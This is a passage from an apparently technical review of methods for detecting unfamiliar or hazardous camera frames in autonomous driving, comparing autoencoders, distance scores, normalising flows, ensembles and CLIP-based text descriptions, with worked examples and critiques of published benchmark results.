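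*Language-Enhanced Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Mao, Jhong and colleagues, 2024) tests how well SelfOracle detects novelty itself, using the CARLA driving simulator. Half of the test frames were novel, so a detector that flagged every frame would have an F1 of 0.67. SelfOracle's F1 was 0.88 or 0.89 for rain, snow, and changes in brightness and contrast, but only about 0.60 for night, fog and three kinds of blur.

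The hardest test used scenes reconstructed from real drives. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) retrained two SelfOracle autoencoders on 125,969 frames and tested them on 100 plans from Alpamayo 1.5, an Nvidia driving model. People had judged nine of the plans unsafe. The VAE flagged none of the nine and raised 3 false alarms on the 91 safe plans. A simpler autoencoder flagged three of the nine and raised 16 false alarms. On 15 more unsafe plans, all from hazardous or unusual scenes, the VAE flagged two and the simpler autoencoder flagged one. The samples are small, and a model can make an unsafe plan in an ordinary scene. Even so, the 77% from the Udacity tracks is a poor guide to how reconstruction error would perform on real roads.

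### Good copies of strange images

Reconstruction error fails to reveal an anomaly when the autoencoder copies it well. *AD4AD* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a well-established weakness. A decoder that has learned to draw edges, shadows and patches of colour can combine them into an object that never appeared in training. A longer latent code improves the copies of normal frames, but it can also improve the copies of strange ones.

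Some novel conditions even make an image easier to reconstruct. Fog and blur remove fine detail, the hardest part to reconstruct, and at night most pixel values are so small that the squared errors are small too. This would explain SelfOracle's low scores on those conditions in CARLA. Stocco and Calzana's convolutional autoencoder shows a similar pattern. It raised false alarms in 2.2% of normal windows but only 0.5% of safe windows in changed weather, which suggests that it reconstructed the altered frames at least as well as the normal ones. The autoencoder caught under 4% of failures.

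A separate problem is that a small object contributes little to a score averaged over the whole frame. The curve that Stocco and Calzana fitted to one set of normal frames implies a mean score of 0.038 and, for a false-alarm rate of 1%, a threshold of about 0.065. Suppose a lost tyre fills 1% of an otherwise average frame. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no pixel can have a squared error above 1, so the tyre can raise the score to 0.048 at most, which is too low to trigger an alarm. Even with the maximum error at every pixel, the tyre would have to fill almost 3% of the frame to trigger one.

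### Distances between representations

A detector can also discard the decoder and compare representations directly. The simplest way is to average the representations $z_1, \dots, z_n$ of the training frames and measure how far a new one lies from that average:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i, \qquad s(x) = \|z - \mu\|.$$

One minus the cosine similarity between $z$ and $\mu$ also works as a score. Either is very fast, since the detector stores a single list and makes one comparison per frame. But both ignore how the training frames are spread around the average. The Mahalanobis distance takes the spread into account through the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together:

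$$s_M(x) = \sqrt{(z - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)}.$$

Suppose a representation has only two numbers, one for the brightness of the sky and one for the brightness of the road. On ordinary days the two rise and fall together. Measure both from their averages, so that $\mu = (0, 0)$, and let

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 24 \\ 24 & 25 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{49}\begin{pmatrix} 25 & -24 \\ -24 & 25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

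Frame A, at (7, 7), has a bright sky and a bright road. Frame B, at (3, −3), has a fairly bright sky and a dark road.

| Frame | Plain distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (7, 7) | $\sqrt{49 + 49} = 9.9$ | $(1225 - 2352 + 1225)/49 = 2$ | 1.4 |
| B (3, −3) | $\sqrt{9 + 9} = 4.2$ | $(225 + 432 + 225)/49 = 18$ | 4.2 |

B is less than half as far from the average as A in plain distance but three times as far in Mahalanobis distance. If the training frames follow a two-dimensional bell curve, about 37% of them have a larger Mahalanobis distance than A, and about one in 8,000 has a larger one than B. A plain-distance threshold low enough to catch B would also flag many ordinary sunny frames.

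The Mahalanobis distance assumes a single cloud of training frames. If the data contain both motorways and narrow streets, the average may fall between two clouds, where no real frame lies. A Gaussian mixture model handles this by fitting several bell curves, each with its own mean, covariance and weight $\pi_k$, and scoring a frame by its negative log-likelihood:

$$s(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(z \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k).$$

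### A memory of normal patches

Nearest-neighbour methods store representations from the training data and measure the distance from a new one to the closest match. They make no assumption about how the representations are distributed. SelfOracle's main competitor in 2019, DeepRoad, did roughly this with whole frames. It took features from a general image classifier and reduced each frame to three numbers, which are probably too few to describe a street. It then averaged the distances to the closest training frames. In Stocco and Calzana's reimplementation, it caught 33% of failures, compared with the VAE's 77%, at a similar rate of false alarms in changed conditions.

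More recent methods divide the frame into patches and store a memory $\mathcal{M}$ of patches from normal frames. Each new patch $p$ gets a score, and the frame can take the score of its most unusual patch:

$$s(p) = \min_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|p - m\|, \qquad s(x) = \max_{p} s(p).$$

Scoring patches separately keeps a small object, such as a lost tyre, from being averaged out, because one unusual patch is enough to trigger an alarm. But every patch can also trigger a false alarm. If a frame has 1,000 patches and each has an independent 0.1% chance of passing the threshold by accident, about 63% of ordinary frames will raise an alarm. The threshold for patches therefore has to be much stricter than one for whole frames.

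### Teacher and student networks

Two networks can also reveal novelty by producing different features for the same image. The teacher is an encoder pre-trained on a large collection of general images, and its weights stay fixed. Engineers train the student to reproduce the teacher's features, using ordinary road frames only. At position $(i, j)$ in the image, the score is

$$s_{ij}(x) = \|T_{ij}(x) - S_{ij}(x)\|^2.$$

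The student has been trained to match the teacher's features on normal patches of road, so their features differ little there. The teacher also produces distinctive features for a deer, because its training covered many kinds of object, but the student was never trained to match those, so the difference is larger. The differences form a map of the frame that shows where the anomaly is.

In some versions, the student is a decoder that rebuilds the teacher's features from a compressed form. These versions resemble autoencoders, but they compare features instead of pixels, so a slight change in brightness matters less than a change in content. They can still fail in one of the ways an autoencoder does, because a student that generalises too well will match the teacher on the deer too.

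### Normalising flows and misleading likelihoods

A normalising flow estimates how densely the training data fill each region of the space of representations. It is a network $g$ that maps representations to a standard bell curve and that can also run in reverse. The density at $z$ follows from the density at $g(z)$, corrected for how much $g$ stretches or squeezes space at that point:

$$\log p(z) = \log \mathcal{N}(g(z) \mid 0, I) + \log \left|\det J_g(z)\right|,$$

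where $J_g$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$. The novelty score is $-\log p(z)$. In one dimension, suppose the training values cluster around 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the flow has learned $g(z) = (z - 10)/2$. Its derivative is ½ everywhere. At $z = 10$ the density is 0.399 × ½ = 0.20 and the score is 1.6. At $z = 16$ the density is 0.0044 × ½ = 0.0022 and the score is 6.1.

Flows used in practice stack many simple layers. A common layer design splits the input into two halves, $x_1$ and $x_2$, keeps $x_1$ unchanged, and replaces $x_2$ with $y_2 = x_2 \odot \exp(s(x_1)) + t(x_1)$, where $s$ and $t$ are small networks and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The layer is invertible because $x_1$ and $y_2$ determine $x_2$, and the logarithm of its Jacobian determinant is the sum of the entries of $s(x_1)$.

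The extra flexibility can make a large difference. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, compared scores on the same representations, using street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset as normal data. One encoder was the image side of Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text prompts. With this encoder, similarity to the mean gave an AUROC of 0.82 on real road hazards, and a flow gave 0.95. On Cityscapes images with objects added by a generative model, the figures were 0.61 and 0.99, though the flow may partly have picked up traces of the editing.

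However, a frame with a high density can still be unfamiliar. In a standard normal distribution with 100 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but almost no data lie near it. The squared distance from the centre averages 100 and rarely falls below 70. A frame exactly at the centre would have a density about $e^{50}$ times that of a typical training frame, yet it would be unlike any frame in the training data. A nearly uniform image, such as a street in thick fog, might land near the centre. One remedy is to flag unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones.

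In one case, Keser and colleagues fitted a flow to 128-number representations from an autoencoder, and the flow's AUROC on real road hazards was 0.42. More often than not, it wrongly gave a frame with a hazard a higher likelihood than a normal one.

### Where the representation comes from

All of these scores depend on the encoder, which can be a network trained on the driving data, a network pre-trained on general images, or the driving component itself. Keser and colleagues tested all three. The table gives miss rates at a false-alarm rate of 5%. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled general photographs, and ResNet-50 and Swin-B are network designs.

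| Source of the representation | Score | AUROC, road hazards | Miss rate, road hazards | AUROC, synthetic rain | Miss rate, synthetic rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder trained on Cityscapes (1,024 numbers) | Flow | 0.68 | 65% | 0.63 | 81% |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | Flow | 0.75 | 63% | 0.97 | 12% |
| ResNet-50 from CLIP | Flow | 0.82 | 52% | 0.95 | 16% |
| Swin-B trained on ImageNet | Flow | 0.86 | 44% | 0.99 | 5% |
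| Swin-B from Grounding DINO | Flow | 0.95 | 16% | 1.00 | 0–2% |
| Segmentation network's own features | Nearest neighbours | 0.68 | 78% | 0.42 | 94% |
| Segmentation network's own gradients | GradNorm | 0.80 | 43% | 0.99 | 0% |

The encoder trained on driving data did badly, even though it was the only one made for the purpose. An autoencoder learns whatever helps it copy pixels, such as layout and brightness, and its training does little to make it separate a crate on the road from a shadow. Encoders trained on general images have learned to tell thousands of kinds of object apart. The two ResNet-50 rows and the two Swin-B rows show that, even when the design is the same, the training data and task matter, mainly for recognising objects, while for rain ordinary ImageNet training was nearly enough.

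A general encoder may have already been trained on the test images. The training data of DINOv2, another encoder in the comparison, include Cityscapes and one of the bad-weather datasets. DINOv2 still did worse than CLIP and Grounding DINO, so prior exposure does not explain the best results.

The Grounding DINO encoder with a flow caught all of the dense synthetic fog but missed 36% of frames with light fog. It missed 35% of frames with real rain, compared with 4% for real snow. The synthetic rain included drops on the lens, which are much easier to detect than a wet street. The encoder processed about 16 full-resolution frames a second on a data-centre graphics card, so a car might have to check only some frames or shrink them.

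Keser and colleagues also checked whether novelty correlated with errors. They took a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, ran it on images of Indian streets, and kept only the quarter of images that the monitor scored as most familiar. The network's average overlap with the correct labels rose from 43.6% to 49.4%. The scores are therefore related to errors, but the gain is small given that the monitor discards three quarters of the images.

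### The driving component's own features

A detector that uses the component's own features needs no second encoder, but its results can be uneven, as the last two rows of the table show. GradNorm, a score based on how a training step would change the network's weights, detected synthetic rain almost perfectly but had an AUROC of 0.45 on the artificially added objects, slightly worse than guessing. These two rows use different scores from the others, so comparing them with the other rows does not isolate the effect of using the component's own features.

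In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) asked whether a component's internal features help to predict its errors. One component they tested was LaneSegNet, which maps nearby lanes from camera images. They counted a frame as a failure if the average error of its matched lanes was above half a metre. Gaussian mixture scores on the internal features predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.73. A small network trained on the same kind of features with labelled failures reached 0.78. Another, which received only the finished lane map and its confidence values, reached 0.825, and adding the internal features did not improve that result.

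The same thing happened with VAD, an end-to-end planner. A monitor that used 512 internal numbers predicted large planning errors with an AUROC of 0.868. One that used 24 numbers describing the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924. Since the error depends on the planned path, this comparison might favour the second monitor. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated it with failures that can't be labelled from the 24 numbers alone, such as contact with the road boundary. The internal features again added nothing measurable.

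When labelled failures are available, monitoring the component's output is the easier first step, and internal features are worth using only if adding them improves detection.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

Another way to use the driving component is to train several copies of it from different random starting weights. The copies learn similar behaviour on the training data, but nothing forces them to agree elsewhere. For $N$ networks with outputs $f_1(x), \dots, f_N(x)$ and average $\bar{f}(x)$, the novelty score is the variance

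$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left(f_n(x) - \bar{f}(x)\right)^2.$$

If three networks output steering angles of 4°, 5° and 6°, the variance is 0.67. If they output −10°, 5° and 20°, the average is still 5°, but the variance is 150.

In 2020, Filos and co-authors applied this idea to planned routes. Each member of their ensemble estimated how plausible a route was, and they treated strong disagreement between members as a sign that the scene was unfamiliar. Grewal and colleagues later tested ensembles of a small steering network, DAVE-2, on the 265 simulated failures described above. The figures are averages over warnings one, two and three seconds before a failure.

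| Monitor | Recall | Precision | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 94% | 78% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 94% | 96% | 17.7 ms |
| One network with random units switched off, 32 passes | 92% | 37% | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% | 12.8 ms |

The ensembles caught at least 92% of the failures of badly trained networks, and the single network with units switched off caught 95%, while SelfOracle caught 57%. The networks that produced these scores were well trained and scored images recorded while a faulty network drove, so they may have been reacting to the car's odd position on the road as it drifted. The percentages are somewhat optimistic for every method, because Grewal and colleagues reported each at the confidence level that worked best on these same failures.

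Model size is the main obstacle to using ensembles with current driving models. A copy of DAVE-2 takes up about 4.7 MB, so even 50 copies are manageable, but five copies of Alpamayo 1.5, which has 10 billion parameters, would have 50 billion. *MarMot* (2023) describes a check for lane-keeping that needs only one network. It alters the image slightly, for example by blurring or mirroring it, and compares the steering commands for the original and altered images. A mirrored road should produce the opposite steering angle, so the novelty score rises as the two commands get further from being opposites.

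### Eight methods on simulated roads

Genilotti and colleagues published the broadest comparison of patch-level methods on road scenes in April 2026. Most of these methods come from industrial inspection, where they detect scratches and dents on products. The test data were 1,850 camera frames of 10 road scenes from AnoVox, a benchmark built in the CARLA simulator. About 14.8% of the frames, or roughly 270, contained an object that did not belong on the road. The methods were trained only on normal frames.

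They ran seven of the eight methods with four pre-trained encoders. WideResNet-50 and the much smaller MobileNet-V2 are convolutional networks, while DeiT-Small and DeiT-Tiny are transformers. The eighth method, Dinomaly, works only with transformers. Each range below gives the lowest and highest figures across encoders, and the times come from an Intel i5 computer.

| Method | How it scores a patch | Image AUROC | Pixel average precision | Memory (MB) | Time per frame (ms) |
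|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaDiM | Mahalanobis distance, separately for each position | 0.96–0.99 | 0.28–0.46 | 13–3,900 | 45–24,000 |
| PatchCore | Nearest neighbour in a memory of normal patches | 0.99 | 0.02–0.09 | 31–184 | 19–333 |
| CFA | Distance to a memory of adapted normal features | 0.72–0.96 | 0.47–0.68 | 7–148 | 9–195 |
| STFPM | Difference between teacher and student | 0.84–0.95 | 0.26–0.42 | 11–199 | 14–120 |
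| RD4AD | Difference between teacher and a student decoder | 0.82–0.98 | 0.02–0.17 | 11–645 | 15–240 |
| Dinomaly | The same, with a transformer encoder and decoder | 0.99–1.00 | 0.66 | 38–149 | 19–45 |
| FastFlow | Normalising flow | 0.96–1.00 | 0.17–0.39 | 13–365 | 14–200 |
| SuperSimpleNet | Network trained on artificial anomalies in the features | 0.45–0.69 | 0.01–0.03 | 8–143 | 18–649 |

PatchCore almost always ranked frames with an anomaly above frames without one, whichever encoder it used, but its maps were among the worst at locating the anomaly. Genilotti and colleagues attribute this to PatchCore's memory, which ignores position. A patch of pavement is normal at the side of the image and strange in the middle of the lane, but PatchCore finds a match for it in either place. PaDiM keeps separate statistics for each position, and its maps were much better.

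If PatchCore's highest scores often fall outside the anomalous object, something else must be helping it pick out the right frames. The small number of scenes may contribute, because neighbouring frames from one scene look nearly identical, and a normal test frame could match the memory more closely than a frame from an unfamiliar road would. An AUROC of 0.99 on ten simulated scenes is therefore weak evidence about real driving.

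Dinomaly was excellent at detecting anomalous frames and accurate at locating the anomalies within them. Its smallest version, Tiny-Dinomaly, uses DeiT-Tiny and had an image AUROC of 0.99 and a pixel average precision of 0.66. It used 37.6 MB of memory and took 19 ms per frame, which is fast enough for a camera running at 50 frames a second. CFA with WideResNet located anomalies slightly better, with a pixel average precision of 0.68, but took ten times as long.

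A larger encoder did not reliably help. PaDiM's pixel average precision was 0.46 with MobileNet and 0.28 with WideResNet. With WideResNet it also used 3.9 GB of memory and took 24 seconds per frame, during which a car at 30 mph travels over 300 metres. PaDiM uses a covariance matrix for every position in the image, and the size of each matrix grows with the square of the length of the representation. CFA, by contrast, did best with WideResNet. Engineers have to choose the encoder and the score together, and the best pair on AnoVox may not be the best on another camera.

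In individual test images, even Dinomaly's maps sometimes marked the wrong region on curved roads and tended to miss very small or distant objects. Scoring patches therefore reduces the problem of the lost tyre without removing it. At 64 metres, the braking distance from 30 m/s, a tyre 60 centimetres across is between 7 and 8 pixels wide in a camera image 1,600 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view. Transformers such as DeiT commonly divide an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so the tyre would fill less than a quarter of one patch, and even less if the system shrank the image first.

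## Comparing camera images with written descriptions of the expected scene

People can't interpret most of the representations in the previous section. If entry 217 of a ResNet vector is unusually high, an engineer can tell that the frame is odd, but not whether the cause is fog, glare or a dirty lens. CLIP can score how similar a frame is to the words "a road in thick fog". This score has an obvious meaning, and a detector can use it as one entry of a representation.

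At a workshop alongside the robotics conference ICRA 2024, Mao and colleagues presented an early direct comparison of this kind of representation with ordinary image encoders. According to the University of Florida's *Language-enhanced OOD detection*, they aimed to let users of automated cars describe in words which conditions they consider normal or abnormal.

### A vector made of sentences

A person writes $m$ sentences about driving conditions. CLIP encodes sentence $j$ as a vector $\kappa_j$ and the camera frame as a vector $q$. The frame's representation is the list of cosine similarities $\pi_j = \text{sim}(q, \kappa_j)$, one for each sentence. Mao and colleagues measure how far this representation lies from the average for normal frames. They split the normal frames into two parts, average the representations in one part, measure the distance of each frame in the other part from that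 average, and fit a Gamma distribution to the distances, as SelfOracle does with reconstruction errors. A threshold at the distribution's 90th percentile should flag about one normal frame in ten.

This example uses three sentences, two new images and invented similarities. The novelty score is one minus the cosine similarity to the average.

| | "A sunny road at noon" | "A road in thick fog" | "A road at night" | Novelty score |
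|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of normal frames | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | |
| New frame at noon | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.0002 |
| New frame in fog | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.020 |

For the foggy frame, the products with the average add up to 0.0621 + 0.0540 + 0.0342 = 0.1503. The two lists have lengths 0.402 and 0.381, so their similarity is 0.980 and the novelty score is 0.020. An engineer can also see that the score reflects a rise in the fog entry from 0.20 to 0.27.

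The noon frame has a similarity of 0.20 even to a sentence about fog because CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of its space, which gives even unrelated pairs a positive similarity. *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards Through Synthetic Images* (2026) therefore recommends comparing any similarity with the baseline for unrelated pairs. The baseline also makes the novelty scores small, because all the entries are positive and of similar size and the lists point in nearly the same direction. As a result, engineers have to fit the threshold to data instead of guessing it.

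Users can change what the detector reacts to by editing the sentences. If fog is acceptable, they can delete the fog sentence, and the foggy frame's score on the other two sentences drops to 0.005. The sentences only determine which differences affect the score, but the recorded noon frames still define what is normal, because they supply the average and the threshold. Writing "fog is normal here" would not change that average, so a user who wanted the detector to accept fog completely would have to add foggy frames to the reference data.

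The detector also has trouble with anything the sentences leave out. A noon frame with a deer in the road might have similarities of 0.27, 0.19 and 0.17, for a novelty score of 0.0004, about a fiftieth of the score for fog. Adding "an animal on the road" would probably help, but this requires someone to anticipate that hazard.

### Ten changes to a simulated town

Mao and colleagues tested the idea in the CARLA simulator, in a town with up to 20 self-driving vehicles. They treated clear weather at noon as normal. The ten abnormal conditions were rain, snow, night, bright light, fog, altered contrast, and four image distortions (defocus, Gaussian, glass and motion). Each test used equal numbers of normal and abnormal frames.

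They compared the sentences with three image encoders: a small VAE trained on the normal frames, and a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), both pre-trained on ImageNet. SelfOracle was another baseline. They tried sentences about normal conditions, sentences about abnormal conditions, and both together.

| Representation | Mean F1 | Worst condition | Best condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE encoder | 0.668 | 0.629 | 0.799 |
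| ViT | 0.734 | 0.647 | 0.956 |
| SelfOracle | 0.737 | 0.598 | 0.891 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.819 | 0.666 | 0.958 |
| Normal descriptions | 0.738 | 0.640 | 0.903 |
| Abnormal descriptions | 0.769 | 0.625 | 0.925 |
| Both | 0.731 | 0.642 | 0.914 |
| Normal descriptions, doubled | 0.782 | 0.653 | 0.921 |
| Abnormal descriptions, doubled | 0.836 | 0.671 | 0.950 |
| Both, doubled | 0.798 | 0.639 | 0.927 |

The paper concludes that abnormal descriptions work best, but this depends on the doubled set of abnormal descriptions, because the ordinary set scored well below ResNet.

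The paper never clearly defines "doubled", but it most likely means that a second batch of sentences was added. Repeating each similarity or multiplying it by two wouldn't change the cosine similarity between a list and the average, so the scores would have stayed the same. If a second batch was added, it raised the mean F1 by 0.067, four times the lead over ResNet, and the number or choice of sentences matters more than the difference between language and images.

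### A detector that flags everything

With equal numbers of normal and OOD frames, F1 depends only on the recall $r$ and the false-alarm rate $f$. For every 100 frames of each kind, the detector makes $100r$ correct alarms, $100f$ false alarms and $100(1-r)$ misses, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{2r + f + (1 - r)} = \frac{2r}{1 + r + f}.$$

A detector that flags every frame has $r = f = 1$ and an F1 of 2/3, or 0.667. The full results contain 280 F1 scores, from 28 representations in ten conditions. Of these, 65 are below 0.667, and another 61 are below 0.70. The VAE encoder's mean F1 is almost exactly 0.667.

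A detector with a low F1 may still be useful. For example, an F1 of 0.667 corresponds to a recall of 55% at a false-alarm rate of 10%. But a detector that always raises an alarm can get the same score, and the paper does not report the recall or false-alarm rates needed to distinguish the two.

The highest F1 score, 0.958, is possible only with a false-alarm rate below 9%, which fits a threshold at the 90% level. The lowest scores are harder to explain. A detector that could not distinguish a condition from normal frames would flag about 10% of the frames in both groups and have an F1 of 0.17, yet none of the 280 scores is below 0.59. Flagging nine frames in ten at random would give 0.64, close to many of the weaker results, so some detectors may have flagged most frames. The description of the threshold does not resolve this, because it defines frames below the threshold as OOD in one sentence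 and as normal in the next.

The 0.017 lead over ResNet is also unreliable, because each method's scores vary between conditions with a standard deviation of about 0.10. The method with doubled abnormal descriptions scored higher than ResNet in six conditions and lower in four.

| Condition | Abnormal descriptions, doubled | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian distortion | 0.940 | 0.694 |
| Snow | 0.883 | 0.783 |
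| Rain | 0.671 | 0.666 |
| Fog | 0.692 | 0.820 |
| Glass distortion | 0.778 | 0.958 |

Without the Gaussian distortion, ResNet would lead by 0.008. The winning set was the best of six language-only representations on the same test data, which favours it in a comparison with a single ResNet. In rain, ResNet was no better than flagging everything, and the doubled abnormal descriptions were only barely better. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their sentences did poorly in rain and attribute this to using the same ones for every condition.

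They also tried adding the similarities to an image encoder's vector or appending them to it. None of these 18 combinations reached ResNet's score, and the best had a mean of 0.785. They recommend an image vector three times as long as the list of similarities, but that ratio was best only for the doubled normal set. The best ratio was four to one for the normal descriptions and one to one for the abnormal ones, so the differences between ratios could easily be due to chance.

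The most important limitation is that no test included an unknown object. All ten conditions changed the appearance of a familiar town. The strongest reason to expect language to help is that it can name objects, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether a written description would help detect an unexpected object such as a deer.

### Familiar and unfamiliar concepts

Evidence that language helps with new content comes from general photographs. In *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the normal data are ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The method gives CLIP $K$ sentences such as "a photo of a chair" and $M$ sentences for anything else, such as "an unrelated object". If $s_i$ is the image's similarity to sentence $i$, and $\hat{k}$ is the normal sentence that fits best, the familiarity score is

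$$S(x) = \frac{e^{s_{\hat{k}}/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K+M} e^{s_i/\tau}}.$$

For an unfamiliar image, the numerator of $S(x)$ tends to be smaller because no normal sentence fits the image well, and the denominator tends to be larger because the other sentences fit better. The novelty score is $1 - S(x)$.

Over four collections of unfamiliar images, this method had an average AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.878 for the best image-only method. The scores were 0.932 and 0.841 on photographs of places, but nearly equal on close-ups of textures, at 0.885 and 0.876. These results fit the idea that sentences help most when the content is new. They don't isolate the effect of the sentences, because CLIP also learned from far more varied images than the ImageNet classifiers did.

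In this method, the sentences define what is normal, so users can add or remove a class by editing a list, without retraining or new reference frames. This is a practical advantage over the method that Mao and colleagues tested. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) also point to this flexibility in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*. They compared 83 versions of CLIP with 127 ImageNet classifiers and found that, among CLIP versions trained on the same source of data without further tuning, those that classified familiar images more accurately were also better at detecting unfamiliar ones. An engineer choosing between two such versions could therefore start by checking how accurately each classifies ordinary road scenes. The finding does not apply across versions trained on different sources, because the relationship changed with the source.

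### Finding the odd image in a collection

CLIP may also be useful without written descriptions. In *Towards Explainable, Safe Autonomous Driving with Language Embeddings for Novelty Identification*, Greer and Trivedi (2024) used only CLIP's image encoder to detect novelty. They measured the angle between every pair of image vectors, grouped images whose vectors were close, and classified any image left outside the groups as novel.

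One experiment used 12 sets of 500 images from LAVA, a collection of road scenes filmed from a vehicle, with one odd image added to each set. A set might contain 500 streets without pedestrians and one with a pedestrian. The method isolated every odd image, but the number of other images it flagged varied widely.

| 500 images | Odd image | Images flagged, including the odd one |
|---|---|---|
| No pedestrians | Has a pedestrian | 3 |
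| Pedestrians | Has none | 88 |
| No traffic signs | Has a sign | 3 |
| Traffic signs | Has none | 35 |

In these cases, detecting something that was present required accepting at most two false alarms, while detecting that something was missing required up to 87, or 17% of the normal images. Some of the false alarms were useful because the images showed debris in the vehicle's path or were affected by condensation, glare or motion blur.

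A second experiment used a fixed camera above a German motorway. In six trials involving fog, snow and a traffic accident, the method flagged only the unusual image. The background barely changes with a fixed camera, so a change in the weather or traffic stands out more than it would from a moving car.

Both sets of results are best cases. Greer and Trivedi tuned the distance limit separately for each image set, which an operator could not do without already knowing the odd image. Each image set also had only one odd image. In a video, ten consecutive frames of the same deer would resemble one another enough to form their own group, and the method would treat none of them as novel. The method is better suited to choosing which recorded images to label than to raising alarms on the road.

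The method used sentences only after detection. A vision-language model described the unusual image and one image from each group, and a language model then explained what made the unusual image different. This can give engineers readable explanations even if the detector uses no text, but the paper gives only examples and does not measure how often the explanations are right.

### Screening dashcam video for hazards

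Two papers from 2026 compare whole scenes with sentences about danger. Both use a margin, which in its general form is

$$\Lambda(x) = \max_{h}\, \text{sim}(x, h) - \max_{n}\, \text{sim}(x, n),$$

where $h$ runs over sentences about hazards and $n$ over sentences about normal driving. An image with a similarity of 0.26 to its best hazard sentence and 0.23 to its best normal one has a margin of 0.03. Subtracting one similarity from another removes much of the baseline that all image-text pairs share.

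Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, applied this to about 200 dashcam videos from COOOL, a benchmark of unexpected road hazards. They paired hazard sentences with normal ones for seven kinds of hazard, plus a general "hazard" prompt, and added ordinary driving footage until half of roughly 68,000 frames showed no hazard. To score an alarm's timing, they divided the number of frames that were both flagged and hazardous by the number that were either. They calculated the same overlap for unflagged and hazard-free frames. If $P$ and $N$ are the two averages, the combined score is

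$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{(1-P)^2 + (1-N)^2}{2}}.$$

| Prompt | Hazard overlap $P$ | Normal overlap $N$ | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low visibility | 0.667 | 0.988 | 0.765 |
| Animal | 0.532 | 0.874 | 0.657 |
| General hazard | 0.589 | 0.556 | 0.572 |
| Construction | 0.381 | 0.989 | 0.563 |
| Road debris | 0.230 | 0.898 | 0.451 |
| Emergency scene | 0.037 | 0.949 | 0.318 |

A detector that never raises an alarm has $P = 0$ and can still score up to 0.29 on this measure, so the emergency prompt is barely better than this trivial baseline. Greer and colleagues suggest that flashing lights are hard to recognise because CLIP processes one frame at a time. The results are more encouraging for low visibility, which includes fog and smoke, and for animals. The animal result is directly relevant to the deer.

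When any one of the seven specific prompts could raise an alarm, the system caught 96% of the hazard videos but raised at least one false alarm in 66% of the ordinary clips. Requiring the general prompt and a specific one to agree cut false alarms to 30% of ordinary clips while still catching 92% of the hazard videos. That is a good tradeoff, but this many false alarms would still annoy passengers. Performance on new videos is probably worse, because Greer and colleagues chose each threshold by trying values on the labelled videos and describe no separate test set.

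These scores measure hazard, not novelty. One hazard sentence in the other paper, *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (Richards, 2026), is "a pedestrian crossing the road". A pedestrian may well call for caution, but the daytime object detector was trained on thousands of them, so an alarm about each one would not indicate that the detector's output had become less reliable.

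### When blur changes the verdict

Richards tested how stable the margin is when the image deteriorates. He took 2,000 road images from the BDD100K dataset, applied seven kinds of corruption at five strengths, and counted how often the verdict changed between "hazard" and "no hazard".

| Corruption | Hazard to no hazard | No hazard to hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 20.1% | 4.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 13.5% | 2.7% |
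| Low light | 12.0% | 3.4% |
| Fog | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Part of the image covered | 2.5% | 15.3% |
| Average of all seven | 9.6% | 4.8% |

The images had no hazard labels, so these figures measure inconsistency rather than error. Even so, a screen that misses hazards when images are blurred or dark would fail in the conditions where the daytime detector most needs a check.

The distance the image vector moved was only moderately related to these changes, which limits its use for detecting them. The rank correlation between that distance and the change in the margin was 0.71 for image compression, 0.46 for motion blur and 0.27 for covered images.

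A short derivation shows why. Suppose the best hazard sentence and the best normal sentence stay the same after the corruption, and write $h^*$ and $n^*$ for their normalised vectors. If $v$ is the normalised vector of the original image and $v'$ that of the corrupted one, the change in the margin is $(v' - v) \cdot (h^* - n^*)$, and therefore

$$|\Lambda(x') - \Lambda(x)| \leq \|v' - v\| \; \|h^* - n^*\|.$$

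The change reaches this limit only if the image vector moves exactly along the line between the two sentence vectors. In Richards's tests, the length $\|h^* - n^*\|$ was between 0.70 and 1.10, depending on the sentences, but the largest observed changes in the margin were about 0.05 to 0.07 times the movement of the image vector. Most of the movement was therefore in directions that did not affect the margin. The verdict may stay the same even when the vector moves a long way, although a small movement can reverse it if the margin was already close to zero.

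Lee and colleagues, by contrast, describe CLIP-based detection as robust to image noise. The two results are compatible. Lee and colleagues corrupted both familiar and unfamiliar images and measured AUROC, which stays high as long as unfamiliar images still rank as more novel, even if every score shifts. Richards kept the threshold at zero, as a car would have to, so the shift changed whether images were classified as familiar or unfamiliar.

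### Wording, absence and small objects

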